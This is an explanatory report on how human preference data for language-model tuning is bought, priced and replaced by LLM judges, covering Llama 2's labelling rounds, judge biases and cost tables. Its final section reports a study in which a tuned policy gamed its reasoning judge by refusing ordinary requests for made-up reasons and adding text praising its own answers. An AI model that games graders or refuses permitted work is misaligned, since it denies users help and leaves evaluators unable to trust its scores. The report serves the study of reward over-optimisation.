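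The developer first chooses a vendor or hires annotators directly. According to Lambert, vendors can't meet demand and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. Some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Security also matters because annotators often work with unreleased models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, one of the largest vendors, after a security breach in March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

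The two sides then agree on written instructions, which set priorities and settle difficult cases. For example, annotators need to know whether a thorough answer with one factual error should rank above a brief answer with none. If the instructions don't cover this, annotators will decide it differently.

Vendors also have to select annotators. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses each applicant, and reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2%. A good applicant may still misread a particular set of instructions, so the first weeks of the contract are partly for calibration. Lambert expects the buyer to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones for poor quality.

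The developer has to keep the current model running for annotators throughout the contract. When annotators judge every turn of a conversation, it continues from the response they pick, so nobody can prepare the later responses in advance. Lambert raises the unresolved question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Prompt writers may favour answers that flatter them, but having someone else judge would make live conversations impractical.

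Vendors also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers must book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks in advance. If a new model is late, its developer can't always postpone the labelling.

As batches arrive, the developer reviews them, discards the bad ones and retrains. Lambert says the data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, an inexperienced team may have to spend the remaining weeks collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

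### Why comparisons go stale

An old comparison may reveal little about the responses that the policy writes now, even though it is still a valid record of what somebody preferred. Suppose tuning raises the share of answers written as step-by-step plans from 1% to 50%, and the developer has 20,000 comparisons between pairs of responses from the old policy. About 400 of these pairs contain at least one plan, which may be enough to learn whether people like plans. But only about two pairs compare one plan with another, whereas about 5,000 would in the same number of pairs from the current policy.

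The old data therefore contain almost no direct evidence about which of two plans is better, but the reward model is now often used to compare plans. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the old data wouldn't reveal the problem, because those comparisons also lack pairs of plans.

Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert notes that answers written by people don't have this restriction, because developers train on them directly and don't need contrasting responses from the model.

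This need for fresh comparisons slows collection because the rounds have to happen one after another, however much the developer spends. The responses for the second round don't exist until the developer has used the first round's labels to tune the model. If each of five rounds takes a week of labelling and a week of training and checking, the project takes ten weeks. Doubling the number of annotators might save half a week per round.

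### Llama 2's labelling rounds

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons to tune the chat version of its Llama 2 model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded how much better the chosen one was on a four-point scale. To make the data more diverse, Meta sampled the responses from different variants of the model, with different amounts of randomness. Annotators had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

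Meta received the comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models and then five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Touvron and colleagues explain that each improvement changed the kind of responses the model wrote, and that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on the new kind. They therefore gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of tuning. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, which works out to about 101,000 comparisons per stage.

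Meta kept its older comparisons when it collected new ones, because they still help with responses that the new ones don't cover. The researchers also kept public comparison datasets in the reward model's training data, since they saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Meta also used the weekly rounds for some inexpensive checks. It held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models on recent responses. It included responses from both the new and the previous policy in the next round of labelling, so the judgements used to train the reward model also showed whether people preferred the new policy.

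To save money and time, Meta chose among candidate models by their reward scores and had people evaluate only the major versions. Over-optimisation makes this practice risky. Touvron and colleagues checked the scores against ratings by three annotators and found them well calibrated overall. They also compared the scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. They suggest that the repeated updates may have prevented divergence.

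This is reasonable evidence that a regularly refreshed reward score can help choose between versions. It doesn't show how much the freshness of the labels contributed, because each batch made the dataset larger as well as newer, and the reward models were still becoming more accurate with more data. A cleaner experiment would tune two copies of a policy on the same number of comparisons, using comparisons from an old version for one copy and from the current version for the other.

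After collecting 27,540 written answers, Meta's researchers found that the model's own responses were often as good as the annotators', so they put more of the annotation effort into comparisons. They also found that written answers from different vendors could lead to markedly different models, which is a reason to check a vendor's work before buying much of it.

### What one comparison costs

The price of a comparison depends on how long it takes to judge, what annotators earn, how many of them judge each pair, how much review the work needs and what the vendor keeps:

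price = hours per judgement × hourly pay × annotators per pair × (1 + review) / share of the bill paid to contractors

where "review" is the cost of checking as a fraction of the cost of judging.

Reading one comparison can take several minutes. In Meta's data, the conversation and one response averaged 798.5 tokens, and a second response added 234. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words per minute, that takes about 3.2 minutes to read. A comparison in the Reddit study would take about 1.3 minutes because the summaries were short. Reading Meta's whole dataset once at the same speed would take about 76,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 38 people. Annotators who have already followed a conversation can skip the earlier turns, but they also need time to write prompts and think about their choice.

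US freelancers who train AI earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, according to Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*. Mercor told CBS News that the jobs it recruits for pay $105 on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor's contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay.

The table uses $31 as the crowd wage and $105 as the expert wage. The other inputs are assumptions: 5 minutes for a crowd judgement, 15 for an expert who has to check the content, a 20% addition for review, and two-thirds of the bill going to contractors. Each price is for one annotator per pair unless the table gives another number.

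| | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one judgement | $2.58 | $26.25 |
| With review | $3.10 | $31.50 |
| With the vendor's share | $4.65 | $47.25 |
| 783 comparisons | $3,640 | $37,000 |
| 4,900 comparisons | $22,800 | $232,000 |
| 4,900 comparisons, three annotators each | $68,400 | $695,000 |

Most companies can therefore afford a single test of whether people prefer one model to another, if the difference between the models is large enough and the task doesn't need experts. But testing each of 20 saved versions of a policy against its predecessor, with 4,900 comparisons each time, would cost about $456,000 at the crowd price and $4.6 million at the expert price, so many teams can't afford human evaluation of every version during tuning.

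Collecting comparisons for training also costs more than running one test. Lambert's $500,000 contract would buy about 108,000 judgements at the crowd price or 10,600 at the expert price. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $6.6 million at the crowd price. If a buyer discards a fifth of the work and still has to pay for it, each usable comparison costs 25% more. These figures exclude the developer's own engineers and the computing needed to run the model for annotators.

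### What experts earn

Expert pay varies so much that quoting a single rate can be misleading. CBS News found Mercor listings at $50 an hour for generalists and up to $350 for psychiatry specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and up to $120 for software engineers.

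Most people who do this work earn far less. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals pays $75 to $200, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Fast Company's reporting and Mercor's pages. The crowd wage in the table may therefore be too high for simple comparisons. At $15 an hour, the price of a crowd comparison would fall from $4.65 to $2.25.

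Vendors have an interest in advertising high pay rates, and the rates they advertise vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled itself, compared offers open to US residents in early December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Advertised rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

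Advertised pay also leaves out unpaid time. A contractor who spoke to Bianet under a false name said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The platform also tripled the number of workers, she said, and she spent unpaid hours waiting for tasks. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks combined. One worker's account can't show how common this is, but shorter time limits risk giving the buyer worse data. Checking a legal argument may take longer than deciding which answer looks more professional, so hurried annotators may judge by appearance.

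### How much of the market is preference data?

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information (*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. In November 2026, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

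Gross revenue includes the money paid to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says that contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue. It puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

These figures show strong demand for human expertise, but not how much developers spend on comparisons. The Information reported in spring 2025 that Mercor's contractors rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach. Mercor also sells evaluations, and in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated environments where models can practise tasks. None of these reports separates preference labels from the rest.

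The same problem affects an estimate of the cost of labelling. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal computing used to train leading models. They divided the combined estimated revenues of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox by the estimated computing cost of training a group of models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

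The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue comes from all their customers and services, including work on unreleased models. The computing cost covers only the final training runs of selected models and excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and the construction of data centres. The ratio could therefore be above 1 even if companies spend far more on computing than on human data.

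Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. But Mercor was too small to drive such an increase in total spending. They quote annualised revenue of about $100 million for Mercor after its rapid rise, compared with revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024. The figure may be an average of individual companies' growth rates.

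Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per item of training data. For MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, they multiply this by about 140,000 items to get $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing for reinforcement learning. The $14 million is what the data would have cost if people had labelled every item, which they don't claim happened. Such items are also often problems with checkable answers, and preparing one can take much longer than judging a comparison.

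A company's total spending suggests a different ratio. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from computing. If human data falls in the second category, it cost less than 71% as much as research computing, even before subtracting salaries. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, and they cover a different year from Zhu and Kang's ratio. They don't contradict that ratio for what it measures, but they make it a poor guide to what a developer spends on human data compared with computing.

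### Votes and thumbs-up buttons

Developers can also collect preferences from their users. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing him two responses and asking which he preferred, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These judgements cost almost nothing to collect, and they are on-policy because they concern the responses of a model in use. However, the developer has to show the model to users first, so this feedback can't replace a check before release.

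A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it doesn't show whether another response to the same prompt would have been better. Some training methods can learn from such feedback, but the share of positive clicks is hard to interpret as a measure of quality because few users click. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied and 2% of them press thumbs-up, while 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Only 44% of the clicks will be positive, and collecting millions more won't bring that figure closer to 80%.

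Changes over time can still be informative. If satisfaction rises to 85% and both groups click as often as before, the positive share rises to 53%. But a redesigned button or an influx of new users could cause the same rise even if the model hasn't improved.

User feedback leaves out people who don't click a feedback button, people who stopped using the product because its answers were bad, and people who never used it. It also leaves out people affected by answers they didn't request, such as the recipient of an email that a model drafted. Voters on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) are self-selected, and their questions may differ from those of the public.

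Users may also be unable to judge what matters most. Someone who asks about the safe dose of a medicine can say whether the answer was clear, but may not know whether it was correct. Two polished answers could get similar votes even if one is dangerous, and collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the difference. A developer can pay a pharmacist to compare them. It can also pay a random sample of users, including those who never vote, to judge responses that already have votes. This would show how far the free votes differ from what users in general prefer.

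## How closely do LLM judges agree with people, and at what price?

A developer who can't afford human judges for every test can give the same comparisons to an LLM judge. In the studies below, an LLM's verdict cost between about a tenth and an eightieth as much as a person's. The saving is worthwhile only if the LLM usually agrees with people, including on the comparisons that matter most to the developer.

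### How a judge compares two responses

A widely used procedure comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

1. The evaluator writes a prompt with a rubric. Theirs tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length and order.
2. The prompt also contains the user's question and the two responses, labelled A and B.
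3. The judge writes a short explanation and then its verdict, which is A, B or a tie.
4. The evaluator swaps the responses and runs the judge again. A response wins only if the judge picks it both times, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie.
5. The evaluator converts the verdicts into a win rate, often by counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose the judge picks the new model's response in both orders on 190 of 500 prompts and the old model's on 140, and the other 170 prompts are ties. The new model's win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win and 58% if they are dropped, so the evaluator should state which rule was used.

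Some evaluators use the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the judge's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" and averaged them over both orders of the two responses. If a response gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its score is 0.65.

A judge can also grade one response at a time, for example from 1 to 10. This scales better, because 20 models form 190 pairs but need only 20 sets of grades. However, grades can miss small differences between two responses and may shift if the judge model changes. Whole-number grades also produce many ties. Lee and colleagues reduced ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a judge that assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 returns 7.4.

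### GPT-4 against human judges

Zheng and colleagues tested their procedure on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena's first month.

On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons when neither called a tie, while two people agreed on 81%. When ties counted as a third verdict, the rates were 66% and 63%. When GPT-4 graded each response separately, its agreement with people was also 85% without ties but only 60% with them. On the Arena votes, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched people's votes 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

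GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which helped to establish LLM judges. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged better than a person. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. Two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. If two people agree on 81% of comparisons, the best possible judge could agree with a person on up to 89%. GPT-4's 85% is a strong result, but it is below that limit.

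Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look good. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, almost as often as GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 was much less consistent when the order of the answers changed, so its figure covers only 51% of the comparisons, while GPT-4's covers 63%. With ties included, GPT-3.5's agreement fell to 54%, ten points below GPT-4's.

Agreement also depends on which comparisons are tested. Lee and colleagues report that PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, matched human labels on 78% of comparisons between Reddit summaries, slightly above the 73% to 77% they cite for agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the annotators had been highly confident, which are probably easier than average. On Anthropic's dialogue data, which they didn't filter this way, the best prompts reached 69% agreement on helpfulness and 72%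 on harmlessness. Smaller judges did worse, and the smallest PaLM 2 model matched human labels on only 63% of the summary comparisons.

When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained points that people had missed, or may just have been well argued. To help tell which, researchers could show people equally fluent arguments against verdicts that they and GPT-4 shared, and count how often they were willing to change their vote.

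### Why rankings are easier than single verdicts

GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models being compared were similar in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. A judge can therefore rank models of widely varying quality well even if it is unreliable on close comparisons.

Averaging over many test prompts also brings LLM judges closer to people. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built 13 simulated annotators from several language models and annotation prompts. These agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). This was not a demanding human standard, since each human label cost $0.30, which buys less than a minute of work at the median wage of $21 an hour. Yet the simulated annotators ranked models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation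 of 0.98.

A judge that often errs on single comparisons can still reliably pick the better of two models if the gap between them is large enough. If the judge makes random errors on 25% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, just as it does with human annotators. On 805 prompts, the size of the AlpacaFarm test, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the judge puts the better model ahead 99.8% of the time. A true win rate of 52% appears as 51%, and the judge puts the better model ahead only 71% of the time.

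More prompts reduce random error but not bias. If the judge also favours long answers, and this lowers the better model's win rate by 3 points, the 55% becomes 52% and the order stays right. But the 51% becomes 48%, and with enough prompts the judge will almost certainly rank the worse model first.

The Spearman correlation hides such mistakes because it depends on how far models are out of place in the ranking. For n models it is

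1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n × (n² − 1)].

In the AlpacaFarm study, simulated annotators ranked ten models in the same order as people did, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.98. With more models, the same correlation allows much larger errors. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, has a GPT-4 judge compare each model's responses with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.98 between an improved version of the leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, over 38 models. At that correlation, a typical model could be about two places out. If a judge swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on through all 38, the correlation would still be above 0.99.

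A developer choosing between two successive versions of a model needs to know which of two closely ranked models is better. In one pair that the simulated annotators ranked in the opposite order from people, one model was fine-tuned on 10,000 written examples and the other on 52,000. People gave them win rates of 44.3% and 40.7% against a common opponent, while the simulated annotators gave them 36.7% and 39.2%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so neither difference is large enough to settle which model was better.

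The other reversal looks much worse. In Dubois and colleagues' study, people narrowly preferred a PPO-tuned model to ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%, while the simulated annotators gave them 46.8% and 61.4%. But people judged a PPO model trained on human preferences, and the simulated annotators judged one trained on simulated preferences, so part of the gap may be a real difference in quality.

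Simulated annotators can also rank models correctly but get the win rates wrong. Both they and people ranked GPT-4 first, but its win rate was 79.0% with the simulated annotators and 69.8% with people.

### Position

Most of the bias measurements in this section come from judge models released in 2023 and early 2024. They show which biases to check for in a newer judge, but not how large those biases will be.

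Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on only 24%. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of pairs in mathematics and coding, but on 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities, where there is usually no single right answer. It was also more consistent when the models being compared differed more in quality, reaching 99% on comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

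Position bias can favour either the first or the second response. On Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so 56% of the time, nearly always choosing the second.

Judging every pair in both orders corrects for most of the judge's position bias but doubles the price. Randomising the order is cheaper and favours neither model on average, but the bias still adds noise. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency between the two orders to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and didn't noticeably raise its agreement with people.

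### Length and style

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

GPT-4 judges still favour longer answers in more ordinary comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Developers could therefore raise their models' leaderboard rankings by making them wordier.

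Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length with a logistic regression. It predicts the judge's verdict from

sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

where the length term depends on how much longer one response is than the other, with diminishing returns for very large differences. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, suppose a model's answers have a length term of 0.6, and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The uncorrected win rate is 55% and the corrected one is 40%.

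With this correction, the win rates of the concise and detailed versions were 41.9% and 51.6%, and AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction also changed the order of some models. An open model that used best-of-16 wrote answers almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's and originally led it by 34.9% to 29.0%. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%.

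The method estimates what the verdict would be if both responses had the same length, but sometimes a longer answer is better because it contains more useful information. People also tend to prefer longer responses. In Lee and colleagues' study, human raters preferred a tuned model's summaries 71% of the time, but only an estimated 59% after a similar correction. The correction can also inflate the scores of very short answers. Cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the bad results to length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the inflated rate to 12.2%.

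Style can affect a judge's grades even when answers are the same length. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 selected conversations and another on their full set of about 125,000. GPT-4 gave the two models' MT-Bench answers almost identical average grades, 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, although the models scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A few thousand good conversations seem to be enough to teach a style that earns similar grades from GPT-4, but not the knowledge that MMLU tests. Evaluators can control for features such as lists with the same kind of regression they use for length, if they know which features to look for, and can report tests of knowledge alongside the judge's scores.

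### The judge's own answers

Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and both GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish that judges prefer their own answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* includes a small comparison of three judges. Compared with the GPT-4 judge, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher, but it also gave three other models win rates that were 6.9 points higher on average. Claude 3 Opus gave itself a win rate 2.9 points higher and the others win rates that were 5.6 points lower on average. This suggests that Mistral favors its own answers by roughly 6 points and Claude by 8.5. But the comparison has no human verdicts on the same answers, so GPT-4's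 judgments may be the wrong ones.

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both preferred the GPT-4 model's answers to their own. The evidence on related models is weaker. The GPT-4 judge scored an older GPT-4 model at 30.2%, higher than Claude's 20.5% but lower than Mistral's 34.3%.

If two models are close, 6 points is enough to reverse their order. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a developer that made neither model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes replacing the single judge with a panel of different models. Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel can average out biases that differ between its members, but not biases they share.

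### Questions the judge can't answer

An LLM judge can miss errors in arithmetic that it can do correctly itself. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the question was how much ten books cost, and the right answer was $280. One response gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as the judge, listed the correct amounts of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second response correct. When it answered the question without seeing the responses, it got $280.

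In 20 tests on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, but it still often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. It failed least often, 3 times, when it first solved the problem in a separate call and its solution was then included in the judging prompt.

That remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on much harder material. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 57% overall, even though it was prompted to write its own reference answer first. Choosing at random between two responses would score about 50%. Stronger models can now solve many more problems, but a developer testing a new frontier model may have no judge that can reliably check its answers to the hardest ones. A trusted answer key or an automatic test is safer where one exists.

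### Expert labels and German comments

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on other kinds of judgement. Both collected labels rather than preferences, so they can't replace the figures for GPT-4, but they show how much results depend on the task and the instructions.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, compared an LLM judge with crowdworkers at deciding whether a passage supported the answer to a search query. They scored both against 700 labels from specialists in language processing. A single Llama 3.3 judge with 70 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) of 73.9%, while the majority verdict of three crowdworkers reached 93.8%. The judge got 97.5% of one class right but only 50.2% of the other.

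Two copies of the same model did much better than a single judge when they had to start from opposite positions and criticise each other's arguments. They agreed within two rounds on 96.5% of the cases, and their balanced accuracy on those cases was 95.2%. Since the model was the same, the large improvement suggests that the single judge's errors came partly from how the researchers used it. But the task has a fairly definite answer, and debate may help less when people disagree about taste.

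Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They gave GPT-5.2 the same two questions as human annotators: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. The model marked 21.8% of about 26,000 comments as hostile. Given a single overall question instead, the same model marked 30.2% of the same comments as hostile. The wording of the rubric therefore changed the verdict on at least 2,196 comments.

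Hakimi and colleagues note that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% that people marked as hostile in a smaller test set. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the test set came from a sample that deliberately included more comments GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. Even on identical comments, the percentages could match while GPT-5.2 and people disagreed about which comments were hostile.

People also found some topics much harder than others. Two annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments in the most contested groups and on over 90% in the clearest. The other machine annotators the researchers tested marked comments about border control and economic competition as hostile too often. An overall agreement rate could hide this kind of error, so evaluators should also report agreement by topic and language.

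### What a machine verdict costs

For a judge that reads each pair in both orders,

price per verdict = 2 × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. They ran the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the summaries. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61. At GPT-4's prices of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, the two runs cost $0.057, which they rounded to $0.06. Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so having a person read the 304 words of a post and two summaries cost about $0.67.

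They acknowledge that the estimate leaves out annotator training, the difference between expert and crowd pay, and the cost of setting up the machine labelling. It also uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels in their experiments. Their method has a second step, in which the judge rereads the prompt along with its explanation before choosing. If the provider charges in full for that step, a verdict costs about $0.11. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking the judge against people, which is $3,640 for 783 comparisons at the earlier crowd price of $4.65 each.

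| Study | Task | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | Comparing two responses | $0.30 | $0.012 | 25 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | Comparing two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 | Labelling one short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 |

The 2026 price of $0.001 isn't directly comparable with the $0.057 that Lee and colleagues paid per verdict, because the comments in the 2026 study had a median length of 14 words and GPT-5.2 read each one only once. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same verdict that cost Lee and colleagues $0.057 would cost about $0.005.

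Reasoning models can use up most of that saving, because they write at length before they answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each order, the same verdict would cost $0.043. Even so, testing 20 versions of a policy with 4,900 comparisons each, on conversations as long as Meta's, would cost about $4,400, compared with the $456,000 calculated earlier for crowdworkers.

More reasoning doesn't always improve an LLM judge's verdicts. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each order of the two answers and averaged the results, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the sampling.

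The amount of computing matters more if a developer uses the judge during training, when every response the policy generates needs a score. A reward model only has to read the response, while a reasoning judge also has to write out its reasoning. If the judge is as large as the policy and its reasoning is as long as the response, judging takes about as much computing as generating the response.

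## Does a judge stay reliable when models are trained to please it?

The agreement rates in the previous section come from responses that nobody had selected to score well with the judge. If a developer uses the judge as the reward in training, the model learns to write whatever responses the judge scores highly. The developer then needs to know how often the judge is right about these new responses.

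High agreement with people on ordinary responses is weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when models are trained to please it. Suppose a judge approves or rejects single responses and agrees with people on 950 of 1,000 ordinary ones. Five of its 50 mistakes are approvals of one unusual kind of bad response, which it always approves. If training raises that kind's share of responses from 0.5% to 80%, the judge's agreement with people falls from 95% to about 19%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

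### Training against reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when LLM judges supervise training. They used a large model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did in their synthetic experiment. This gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its grades.

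The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its grades.

The judges then provided the rewards for tuning three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tuning used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt from the policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts during training.

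Non-reasoning judges produced the familiar over-optimisation. Most policies eventually got the highest possible grade from the judge that trained them, but their grades from the gold judge fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and raised the peak gold-judge grade. The researchers also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. An evaluator would have seen high grades from both the training judge and the gold judge, which had never rewarded the policy directly.

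In the 100 examples the researchers inspected, a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had consistently learned to refuse ordinary requests for made-up reasons and to add text claiming that its own answer was good. The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low grades to responses written to manipulate the grader, but neither this instruction nor more specific warnings helped.

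The same policy also did well on the 250 creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The prompts and the form of judging differed from those in training. The policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the other part of the benchmark, which includes software and mathematics problems, it scored only 39.1%.

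A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other part after a statistical correction for style. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so the correction removed only a small part of the policy's advantage.

### Why agreement gave no warning

Before any tuning, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and reported it on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

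| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades late in tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

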